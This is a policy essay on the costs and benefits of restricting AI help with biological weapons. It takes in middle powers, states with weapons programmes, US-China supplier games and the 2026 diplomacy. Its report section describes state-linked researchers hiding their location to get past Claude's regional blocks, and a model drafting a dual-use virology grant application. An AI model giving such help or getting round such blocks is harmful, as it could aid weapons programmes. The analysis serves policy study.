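Middle powers such as Australia, India and Argentina have more laboratories and more influence than the poorest states, but they get most of their advanced AI from abroad. They benefit when American and Chinese developers keep terrorists from misusing models, without paying for the safeguards themselves. They worry that a supplier may one day apply the same controls to them.

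A country's access to a foreign AI model can depend on a company's decision. Volz reports that Anthropic already blocks users in some regions. A government whose hospitals and biodefence laboratories rely on such a model could lose access because of a trade dispute, a change in the supplier's laws or a new safety policy. The loss would do the most harm in an epidemic, when the country could not quickly build a replacement. Brockmann wrote in 2025 that the Trump administration seemed to be moving away from controls agreed by many countries and towards targeted measures of its own, which would give importers less say.

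The Australia Group makes decisions by consensus, so members such as India and Mexico can each block changes to its control lists, a power that importers of AI lack. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, calls for the Group to prioritise AI. Members discussed AI at their June 2026 meeting, but the chair's statement records only that they noted its benefits and risks.

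Votes on China's three resolutions suggest that middle powers can think export controls are useful and still object to a system in which other countries decide who gets the technology. No member of the Group voted in favour, but India abstained all three times, and Argentina abstained twice before voting against in 2024. Kazakhstan, which has voluntarily followed the Group's rules since 2015 without being a member, voted for all three.

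A middle power could reduce its dependence by adopting open-weight models, which no supplier can withdraw. But terrorists could use the same models, so this would give up some of the safety that restriction is meant to provide. The middle power could instead ask for guaranteed access for approved institutions, particularly during outbreaks, and offer to vet its researchers in return. A government with good laboratories and a capable regulator could make that offer credibly. If suppliers accepted it, a middle power would probably gain from restriction. Without such a guarantee, it might reasonably prefer a less capable model that it controls.

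### The cost to medicine, vaccines and biodefence

Any restriction will stop some useful research, because a request that could help make a weapon may look the same as one that could help make a vaccine. Anthropic blocked the research described in its September report without establishing whether it was legitimate. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Volz that the abilities that could bring medical breakthroughs could also let "bad actors hide in plain sight".

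Even a very accurate filter will mostly block legitimate researchers, because they vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose that a million biologists use a model for honest work and ten people use it to plan an attack. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1% of the biologists will stop nine attackers and 10,000 biologists.

Trusted access can reduce these errors, since a developer can check a university once and then let its researchers work without further checks. But it favours institutions the developer already knows. A new laboratory in a poor country may lack the records or contacts to prove it is trustworthy, even though its work may be more urgent. Governments could vouch for their own laboratories, but supplier states may not trust every government.

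Figures for lost research are scarce, even for ordinary export controls. Several people interviewed for *BWC Article X* cited data showing that sanctions had led to very few refusals, and some called the complaints exaggerated. But official figures leave out sales that companies never attempt. A company may avoid a sanctioned country because the paperwork is difficult or because it fears offending another government, even when the law exempts medical goods. One expert described serious obstacles to getting supplies for medical research, including vaccine research. AI restrictions could cause similar unrecorded losses if biologists stop asking a model for help because they expect it to refuse.

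Restriction could slow vaccine research enough to cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, denying terrorists access avoided an expected loss of $10 billion over ten years. Suppose the same country also faces a 20% chance of a natural epidemic that would cost it $1 trillion, an expected loss of $200 billion. If the restriction delayed vaccines and treatments enough to make that epidemic 5% more costly, the expected loss would rise by $10 billion, cancelling the benefit. The delay would also make any attack more harmful.

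Whether states without biological weapons programmes gain depends heavily on how much the restriction slows research, which nobody has measured well. Blocking a few dangerous tasks for users who have not been vetted might barely affect vaccine development, but blocking most advanced virology could slow it considerably. The loss would be worst for countries that have no model of their own to use instead.

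## Do states with biological weapons programmes gain from restriction?

A state with a biological weapons programme faces most of the dangers that other states face, including terrorist attacks and epidemics. But restriction could also harm its weapons programme, because its scientists may want the restricted models and checks on users may reveal what those scientists are doing. The US compliance reports accuse Russia and North Korea of having such programmes, and neither government publicly explains how it weighs these considerations. Outsiders have to infer their reasoning from what these states propose in diplomacy and from programmes that later came to light. Since September 2026, outsiders have also had a few accounts of what state-linked scientists asked an AI model to do.

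### Dangers that a weapons programme does not remove

If terrorists released a contagious disease, or one escaped from a foreign laboratory, it would threaten Russians and North Koreans as much as anyone else. Having biological weapons would not protect them. Their weapons scientists might have vaccines against the agents they work with, but those would help only if someone else released the same agents.

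A contagious weapon could spread back to the state that released it, which War on the Rocks' *The Biological Weapons Taboo* calls the "boomerang effect". Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, think COVID-19 has probably made governments even less willing to release a contagious pathogen on purpose. They argue that a massive release would serve nobody except perhaps an apocalyptic group. If they are right, a worldwide ban on AI help with pandemic pathogens would barely set back a state's weapons programme, and it would make the state safer from accidents abroad and from groups that do not care about blowback.

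Governments with biological weapons programmes have often had armed opponents at home. According to Cross and Carus, Rhodesia and apartheid South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas. If the guerrillas had been able to retaliate with such agents, both governments would have lost an advantage and faced a new danger. A government fighting an insurgency therefore has a strong reason to keep AI from giving small groups that ability.

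Russia has asked for restrictions of this kind. In March 2016 it proposed a treaty against chemical and biological terrorism, and its delegation argued that the treaty "would not hinder anyone's security", according to a UN Geneva meeting summary (2016). TASS's *Russia's idea of convention against chemical terrorism winning more supporters* reports that Russia's UN ambassador told the Security Council that armed groups such as Islamic State had gained access to places where chemical weapons could be made, and that Resolution 1540 was not enough. The United States doubted that the law had a gap to fill, according to an earlier UN Geneva summary (2016).

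Russia may have wanted diplomatic credit as much as protection. Either way, the treaty, like Resolution 1540, was unlikely to threaten a state's own laboratories, so a government with a secret weapons programme could have sincerely supported it.

The benefit of restriction depends on whether armed groups would use AI's help if they had it. Cross (2021), in *Biological Weapons in the 'Shadow War'*, thinks the danger from terrorists fell after 2001. Al-Qaeda lost its refuge in Afghanistan that year and never rebuilt its biological work, and Islamic State produced chemical weapons but no biological ones. Cross, a former US intelligence officer who analysed biological weapons, wrote this before current AI models existed.

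The danger from neighbouring states is less certain. In theory, one state's programme could frighten a neighbour into starting its own, and AI could speed up that work. Cross and Carus find little historical evidence of programmes starting this way. Poland, for example, began a programme in the 1930s, but historians cannot tell whether it was responding to a suspected Soviet programme or preparing to sabotage an occupying army.

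### Keeping a rare capability rare

A state that already has a weapon gains an advantage if its opponents cannot get one. Japan's biological attacks on China in the Second World War are the only large-scale use of such weapons on record, and Cross points out that China could not retaliate in kind. The Soviet Union later had a similar lead over the United States but never used it.

A monopoly on biological weapons is worth much less than one on nuclear weapons, because a government that hides its programme gains no prestige and can hardly threaten anyone. Cross and Carus write that countries rarely keep stockpiles, and that large programmes have relied on factories that could fill weapons when needed. Outsiders cannot measure such a capability, so a government may not know whether it is ahead of its rivals. A lead is useful mainly to a government that intends to attack.

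Russia and North Korea also cannot keep AI help rare on their own. They benefit when American and Chinese developers refuse to help terrorists or hostile neighbours, but they have little say over those decisions, and the developers may refuse them too. China is the only one of the four states in the US findings that could do much to restrict others' access while preserving access for its own scientists.

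### The value of having other suspects

A state that wants to attack in secret is worse off if few others could have carried out the attack, because investigators will soon suspect it. Wide access to AI would lengthen the list of suspects, making the attack harder to attribute and easier to deny.

Suppose investigators find evidence that is four times as likely to appear if one particular state carried out an attack as if anyone else did. If only that state and one other could have done it, and both seemed equally likely at first, the evidence raises the probability that the state is guilty from 50% to 80%, or 4/(4 + 1). If 20 equally likely states and groups could have done it, the same evidence raises the probability from 5% to about 17%, or 4/(4 + 19), and few governments would retaliate on a 17% chance.

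Investigators also look at motive and opportunity, so real suspects are never equally likely. In the *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026), for example, the five governments announced that laboratory tests had found a frog toxin in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in a Russian prison in 2024. They said Russia had the means, motive and opportunity to poison him, and accused it of breaking both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties. Russia called the accusations "absurd insinuations", according to Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*.

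The same governments argued that only Russia had the combined means, motive and disregard for international law to carry out two earlier nerve agent poisonings. That argument would be weaker if many others could make the poison. Their ability to make it would matter much less for Navalny's death, because few people besides his jailers could have reached him.

The earlier formula for a state's net gain left out this loss of cover. Adding it as D gives:

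net gain = (p0 − p1)H + A − C − W − D

In the earlier example, which left out D, keeping terrorists away from AI was worth $6 billion to a state with or without a weapons programme. Including D lowers that value for a state with a programme, because the state loses some of its cover when terrorists stop being plausible culprits. It would oppose the restriction if it valued the lost cover at more than $6 billion.

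For assassinations, D is probably much smaller than that. Rio and Cross (2026) note in *Silent Killers, Not Signals* that governments caught poisoning people have usually faced diplomatic expulsions and symbolic sanctions. A government that expects mild punishment has little to gain from better cover. Cover would be worth more to a government planning a large attack, because the victim might respond with military force. But a large attack with a contagious agent would also carry the greatest risk of blowback.

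### What checks on users might expose

Intelligence agencies have a poor record of finding biological weapons programmes. Cross lists the Soviet, Iraqi, Rhodesian, South African and Chilean programmes among those that Western agencies missed or misjudged. Agencies also wrongly suspect countries of having programmes. Seth Carus, cited by Paxton and Yassif, counted 44 countries that had come under suspicion since 1915, 18 of which probably never had a programme.

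AI companies may see information that intelligence agencies cannot, because a scientist who uses a closed model sends its developer a description of the problem and often a draft of the results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that developers will increasingly learn things about biological threats that governments do not know, because researchers unintentionally disclose secrets.

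Restriction could increase the risk that a secret weapons programme is exposed. Trusted access would require a laboratory to identify its staff and explain its work. A vaccine institute could do this honestly, but a secret weapons laboratory would have to lie to the developer or do without the model. If a government ran the checks itself, the records would stay inside the country, but defectors and later investigators might still obtain them. Rio and Cross note that much of what the public knows about Soviet and South African poisoning programmes came from defectors and official inquiries.

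A weapons programme may have little interest in a foreign company's closed model, even if it is the best one available. Its scientists would be safer using a domestic model or running an open-weight model on their own computers. Its government could therefore tolerate restrictions on foreign closed models but resist any agreement that covered the models its own laboratories run.

### Five research projects in Anthropic's threat report

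Anthropic's report, published in September 2026, is the main public evidence of what state-linked biologists want from leading models. It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude from regions where the company does not offer it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among other places (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company does not say which countries the researchers were in or name their institutions, and it does not assert that any of them intended harm.

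| Institution | Apparent purpose | Why it concerned Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Military research institute, with civilian researchers | Funding to study how a virus could become more harmful | The military link, and the danger of the result |
| Credible research institution outside the United States | Studying how an animal virus adapts to new hosts | The work could help a virus cause a pandemic |
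| State-associated infectious disease laboratory | Funding to study how some viruses resist the immune system | The same knowledge could weaken or strengthen a virus |
| State-supported research programme | Finding painkillers and other medicines among natural toxins | Some of the molecules could incapacitate people |
| National public research programme | Redesigning toxins, mostly for treatments | The researcher kept progress reports deliberately vague |

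*The five biological cases in Anthropic's report of September 2026.*

In the second case, the researcher had access only to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In the third, a much stronger model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity connected to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic does not say how many.

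People who read the report before publication disagreed about what it showed. Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official who wants to deny Russian, Chinese and North Korean researchers access to such models, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the first project into a weapon, but he was concerned that a military institution was doing such work.

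The published evidence does not support Weber's description. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report cause disease naturally somewhere in the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The American military also pays for infectious disease research to protect its troops. Researchers who conceal their location may be hiding a weapons programme, or they may just want the best tools for their careers. To tell the difference, Koblentz would look at the researchers' publications, their funding and any other evidence that the country has an active programme.

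Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Scientists in a similar programme today would make honest requests, believing in their stated purpose. Whether a request looks suspicious is therefore weak evidence of whether it serves a weapons programme.

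The report's cases on conventional weapons are much clearer, because Anthropic names the countries and says what the users were trying to build, such as guided rockets in Yemen and targeting software in China. It links the developer of that software to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. So some military researchers will use an American company's model for weapons work despite the risk of exposure. Scientists in a biological weapons programme might do the same, but they have more to hide, since almost every country has promised not to have one.

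These cases suggest that the states concerned would lose something from restriction, whether or not any of the researchers worked on weapons. If the 30-day sweep is typical, most of the loss would be ordinary science, which belongs in C with the other civil losses. Nobody outside their governments can say how much of it, if any, belongs in W, the value of access to a weapons programme.

### How much use states have made of biological weapons

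If biological weapons are of little use, as Cross and Carus argue, W should be small. They count about two dozen countries that have had organised programmes since the start of the 20th century. Seven had programmes between the world wars, and the number with active programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Based on US findings that Russia and North Korea have programmes, the number today would be two, or four if Iran and China also have them.

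Most of these programmes were short-lived. They typically employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have been able to spread biological agents over large areas. Many programmes began because an influential scientist promoted the idea, and officials looked for a military purpose afterwards.

The exact counts are uncertain. In 2021, Cross cited earlier research by Carus that found 15 programmes up to the end of the Cold War, during which five to eight were running at any time. Later figures are higher and rely partly on unpublished research, so historians are probably still discovering old programmes. The counts may also miss current programmes that have not yet been discovered.

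Cross and Carus conclude that advances in biology and AI are unlikely to start an arms race. They attribute the decline in biological weapons programmes mainly to the weapons' lack of military value, and less to treaties and moral disapproval. The number of programmes peaked in the late 1970s, just after the BWC took effect, which supports that ranking. They also point out that biology has advanced enormously without a corresponding rise in the number of programmes.

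Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence agencies can hardly detect small programmes, which weakens that last point because a modest rise might go unnoticed. Their article, from October 2025, also predates the models that most interest expert biologists.

Their explanation also makes their forecast depend more on AI. If states avoid biological weapons because the weapons work badly, better ones could change their minds. A strong taboo, which War on the Rocks suggests is the main restraint, would still apply to a more useful weapon. Biberman (2021) argues in *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* that recent and expected advances in synthetic biology, AI and nanotechnology solve the problems of precision and delivery that had made biological weapons impractical.

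Biberman's conclusion rests on interviews and on technology, some of which did not yet exist. No published trial has shown that AI can give a weapon predictable effects. Cross and Carus reply that people who expect technology to create demand for biological weapons ignore money, organisation and politics. Their argument is stronger than Biberman's for large military programmes at present, but it would weaken if AI-designed agents proved reliable in tests.

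Low military value does not necessarily make states more eager to restrict AI. If biological weapons are of little use to anyone, a state gives up little by accepting restrictions, but the restrictions also prevent fewer attacks. Cross and Carus think only apocalyptic groups would try to cause a pandemic, and say extensive searches have found no such groups today. A government that believed them would put both W and the chance of an attack close to zero, and might decide that restriction was not worth the effort.

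### Assassination and sabotage

Cross and Carus make one exception to their argument, for assassinations and other small operations. This exception covers much of the modern record, because most programmes since the Second World War have belonged to intelligence and security services that wanted to kill particular people without anyone noticing.

Rio and Cross count more than 100 known operations since 1946 in which states planned or attempted to kill someone with a poison or toxin. At least 16 states were responsible, including democracies such as Britain, France and the United States. Apartheid South Africa accounts for 27, about as many as the Soviet Union and Russia together. The true total is probably higher, since almost all of the known operations were discovered because something went wrong.

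Many of these operations used chemical poisons, so the count overstates the role of biological weapons. Almost all of the biological cases involved toxins. Cross and Carus know of only one case in which anyone considered using an infectious agent.

Some commentators think Russia chooses exotic poisons to send a message to its opponents. If so, it would want people to know who was responsible and would gain nothing from hiding its role. Rio and Cross argue instead that Russia tried and failed to conceal its poisonings. Navalny's family and associates had to smuggle samples out of Russia before anyone could identify the toxin, which suggests that the killers did not expect it to be found.

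The argument that biological weapons have little military value mostly does not apply to assassination or to some kinds of sabotage. To poison one person, an assassin needs very little material, does not have to predict how a disease will spread, and may benefit if the effects are slow. Cross and Carus mention attacks on crops, livestock and infrastructure as possible uses short of open war, and Cross adds attacks by special forces on ports and airfields just before a conflict.

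Security services have poisoned people for decades without advanced AI, so assassins do not necessarily need it. Rio and Cross suggest that AI, among other technologies, may make it easier to prepare and deliver toxic agents, but they give no example. AI would be more valuable to assassins if it helped to create substances that laboratories could not identify. Two of Anthropic's cases involved toxins, but the researchers described mostly medical aims, and the report does not connect them with a security service.

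A government that wants only to poison its opponents does not need AI that could make a virus more contagious, so it could accept strict limits on that kind of help with almost no effect on its programme. Limits on toxin research would hinder it more. This difference may shrink if, as Rio and Cross fear, scientists learn to make infectious agents that affect only chosen targets and do not spread. Such agents would reduce the risk of blowback, which currently gives even a ruthless government a reason to avoid contagious weapons.

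### Restriction for others and access at home

A state with a biological weapons programme benefits most when terrorists and hostile neighbours cannot get AI help but its own laboratories can. It then keeps the protection that restriction provides and any advantage of having weapons that few others have, while its programme loses only some cover. If it must choose between restrictions on everyone and restrictions on no one, its preference depends on whether it fears others' weapons more than it values its own.

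China supports non-proliferation but also demands access to technology. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) calls for advancing both non-proliferation and every country's right to use science and technology peacefully. Russia co-sponsored the first resolution on this subject (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation*, 2021). The General Assembly adopted it by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2021).

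China takes a similar position on AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Yet the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks.

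None of this is evidence of a weapons programme. Pakistan, Cuba and Cambodia also co-sponsored the 2021 resolution, and a country concerned only about its hospitals and universities would have the same reasons to want access. Foreign governments cannot tell from such a position whether a state wants access for medicine or for weapons.

A government may also be divided over restriction. Cross and Carus note that leaders sometimes know little about the programmes under them, and that the Nazi SS pursued biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders. Diplomats who sincerely support restriction may not know that one of their own country's security services depends on access to the capabilities they want to restrict. Those who do know usually run the programme, and they have the most to lose by telling the diplomats how restriction would harm it.

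## Why have states with a common interest not reached an agreement?

China and the United States would both be safer if terrorists could not use AI to make biological weapons, and even a state with a weapons programme usually shares that interest. Yet the two countries, which are the main suppliers of AI models, have not agreed on any limit to the biological help their models provide. Distrust is part of the reason, but even states that understand each other well can fail to reach an agreement that serves them both, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

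### A game between two suppliers

Suppose two supplier states each have a model with the same dangerous biological capability. Each can restrict the capability or release it, and if either releases it, terrorists everywhere can use it. A state that restricts loses c, through slower research and the work of checking users. If both restrict, each also avoids harm worth B, so each gets B − c. A state that restricts alone gets −c, because the capability spreads anyway. A state that releases alone gets m, the market gain from customers its rival turned away. If neither restricts, neither wins customers from the other and each gets 0.

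| This state's choice | Other state restricts | Other state releases |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | B − c | −c |
| Release | m | 0 |

*What one state gets. The other state faces the same choices.*

As long as B is greater than c, each state is better off if both restrict than if both release. But if one expects the other to release, it should release too, since restricting alone costs it money and brings no benefit. If it expects the other to restrict, its choice depends on m.

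In the earlier example, keeping terrorists out avoided $10 billion of expected harm and cost $4 billion, so B − c is $6 billion. If m is $3 billion, a state that expects its rival to restrict does better by restricting too. Once both restrict, neither has a reason to stop, but neither wants to restrict first. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. If m is $8 billion, a state does better by releasing whether or not its rival restricts. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release and get nothing, although each would have gained $6 billion if both had restricted.

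In an assurance problem, each state mainly needs good evidence that the other will restrict. In a prisoner's dilemma, the states also need a penalty or a payment that brings m below B − c.

Even an assurance problem can be hard to solve. If a state thinks its rival will restrict with probability q, restricting is worth qB − c on average and releasing is worth qm. Restricting is better only if q is greater than c/(B − m), which is about 57% when m is $3 billion. If m rises to $5 billion, the state must be more than 80% sure that its rival will restrict. If m stays at $3 billion but cheaper safeguards cut c from $4 billion to $2 billion, the threshold falls to about 29%.

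Nobody has measured m, but it surely depends on what the states agree to restrict. A company loses few customers when its model refuses a few dangerous requests, so the common guidelines that Kyle Chan proposed probably pose an assurance problem. Companies would lose much more business under an agreement to stop publishing capable open-weight models, so that agreement could easily pose a prisoner's dilemma. A large m for either state is enough to prevent an agreement, because the other state then has no reason to restrict alone.

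Political leaders often talk as if m were large. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Before Trump and Xi met in May, *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) reported that many policymakers in both countries feared that guardrails, including limits on help with biological weapons, would let the other side race ahead.

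The game understates how much a state with a clear technical lead can gain by restricting alone. Its restrictions can make it safer until others catch up, which helps to explain why American developers added safeguards in 2025 without waiting for Chinese developers to do the same. The game also understates the difficulty of controlling companies. A developer collects most of the market gain from a release, while the whole country bears the harm of an attack, so a government that promises restriction has to be able to impose it on developers.

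The suppliers will also face the same choice with each new generation of models, which can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. With m at $8 billion, a state that releases gains an extra $2 billion this time, but it loses $6 billion in every later round if its rival then stops restricting. The threat of that loss deters a state only if it expects its rival to notice the release.

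### What each side can check without inspectors

Some promises are easy to check. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American researchers can download the model and test what it refuses without Beijing's permission. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites one such evaluation, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making biological weapons. Chinese researchers can test publicly sold American models in much the same way, if they can get access. Such tests can miss weaknesses, but they would probably show whether a supplier was ignoring an agreement on refusals.

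Outsiders cannot easily check what a government does with AI models it keeps to itself. It might give its military laboratories a version without safeguards, or secretly sell one to a friendly state. Inspectors would need access to computing centres and laboratories to rule this out, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already failed once to agree on laboratory inspections.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

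From 1995 to 2001, BWC members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. Under the draft, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted visits to them. Members could also have requested an investigation of a suspected violation, and a new international organisation would have run the system. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

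American officials argued that the inspections would be too weak to catch a determined cheat and would still endanger biodefence work and companies' secrets. Both objections can be true, because an inspector who visits a vaccine factory may learn a lot about how it makes vaccines and nothing about whether the same staff make weapons elsewhere. Biological inspectors also can't rely on comparing the quantities that enter and leave a plant, as chemical inspectors can, because a small sample of a microbe can be grown into a large stock. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive.

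The American government also had work that it did not want to explain. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed secret biodefence projects. In one, officials had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether others could do so. The government said the projects were defensive and legal, but an American inspector who found such a factory in Iran or Russia would probably have suspected a weapons programme.

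### When monitoring exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman, who explained the nuclear treaty as collusion between the superpowers, generalised this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals that both arm often end up no safer from each other than if neither had, and both have paid for the weapons. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so rarely agree not to arm and save the money.

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that an agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but that monitoring also reveals things a rival could use in a war. One of its cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections thorough enough to show that Iraq had disarmed could also have helped the United States plan attacks on the Iraqi government. If no level of monitoring is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two cannot make a deal,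 even though both would prefer disarmament to an arms race.

This difficulty would affect both the biological and the AI parts of an agreement. Records from a biodefence laboratory can show which diseases a country cannot yet protect its soldiers against. To find out what a model can do, inspectors might ask for its weights, training data and usage records, which a rival could use to copy it. Companies already worry about copying. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* mentions that three major American developers have reported distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one.

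Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why this problem is worse for some technologies than others. It depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated information when the technology is widely used. Intercontinental missiles were a fairly easy case because the superpowers could count each other's launchers from satellites without entering a factory. Biotechnology is deeply integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, so Volpe puts it in the "dead zone" for arms control. General-purpose AI probably belongs there too.

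These theories explain why states have no verified ban that covers their own laboratories. They explain less well why China and the United States have no common rules on what public models should refuse, since each could check the other's compliance from outside. Commercial rivalry and suspicion are more likely obstacles to that smaller agreement.

### How restriction can look like a threat

Restriction can also create suspicion. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published during Xi's state visit in September 2026, Nathan Paxton argues that perceptions may contribute more than actual capabilities to the danger from AI and biological weapons. He notes that American politicians and AI executives want to keep their lead in AI and lock China out of the gains, while some prominent people predict that AI could end humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both messages may conclude that the United States is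 keeping a potentially catastrophic technology for itself, and may discount its reassurances.

Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival's ambiguous actions and to let suspicion in one area spread to others. Worry about American economic or military power might lead China to revise its view of whether the United States wants biological weapons. China might then expand its biodefence work, which would look threatening to American analysts. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures frighten another into taking its own.

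Paxton does not show that Chinese officials have reasoned this way, and refusing to sell a product is weak evidence of a plan to attack. But leaders have misread clearer signals. Matthew Meselson thought the Soviet leadership might have seen even Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons as a trick.

If Paxton is right, the benefit of shutting out a rival is smaller than it seems. In the earlier example, excluding rival states cut the chance of a biological attack from 3% to 2.8%, a reduction worth $2 billion. If exclusion also led a rival to start or expand a weapons programme that raised the chance by 0.2 percentage points, the safety benefit would disappear. A restriction aimed only at terrorists carries less of this risk, because the rival's hospitals and laboratories keep their access.

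### Trump's plan to verify the treaty with AI

In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. The offer was surprising because the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think-tank, noted encouraging signals from Russia, which has often obstructed BWC talks, and urged members to act quickly. It suggested that the chance to export American AI might keep the US government interested. It also warned that BWC negotiations move slowly, that Trump prefers quick deals, and that his administration might turn to other forums.

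AI could help with verification by comparing a country's yearly declarations with its scientific publications, equipment purchases and satellite images, and pointing human analysts to discrepancies. It could not determine whether a laboratory's purpose was defensive, and compliance with Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention depends on that purpose. Governments would also have to agree on who ran the system and what data it received, and a country that refused to show American inspectors its laboratories would be unlikely to give the same information to an American model.

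The proposal has not led to an agreement. The BWC talks were deadlocked by the end of 2025. According to NTI, when members met again in August 2026, they made progress mainly on a proposed mechanism for reviewing science and technology, including how often it should report. The working group still has to make recommendations on seven subjects, including verification.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

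The US and Chinese governments came closest to the agreement in the game at Trump and Xi's Beijing summit in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in an interview that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead.

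By September the talks had turned to emergencies. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York but kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

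Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both governments' statements. The passages are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither mentions biology, terrorists or the protocol that Bessent had described in May.

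Chan had suggested a hotline and common guidelines on what models should refuse. The governments have agreed on something like the hotline, but not the guidelines. A hotline might prevent a crisis from getting worse after an attack, but it would not stop attackers from using a model.

It is also unclear when anyone would use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert. If a developer caught a group using its model to plan a biological attack, that might be a reportable incident or a matter for the police. The governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange either.

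Bessent's own plans were somewhat broader. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could cover tests of biological capabilities, but he did not promise that in his published remarks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

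Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this a major achievement of the trip. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention biology. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding on military AI would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

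Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that rivalry over AI would not affect the military agreement. If Paxton is right, the rivalry and the agreement are harder to separate, because Chinese leaders will judge American promises about safety partly by what the United States withholds. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

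### Talks among larger groups of countries

The Biological Weapons Convention's working group could cover AI in its work on new science, but it decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. It has one five-day session left, in December 2026, to settle its disputes, including a long-running one over export controls, before members review the treaty in 2027.

Governments have found it easier to agree on general concerns than on specific limits. At an AI safety summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, joined the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration names biotechnology as an area of special concern but sets no common limits on risk, so developers cannot use it to decide how much biological help an AI model should be allowed to give.

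The most detailed text on AI and biology, INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, comes from people who cannot commit any government to it. It grew out of an unofficial dialogue among retired generals, diplomats and other experts from 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Fifteen organisations endorsed it, among them Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

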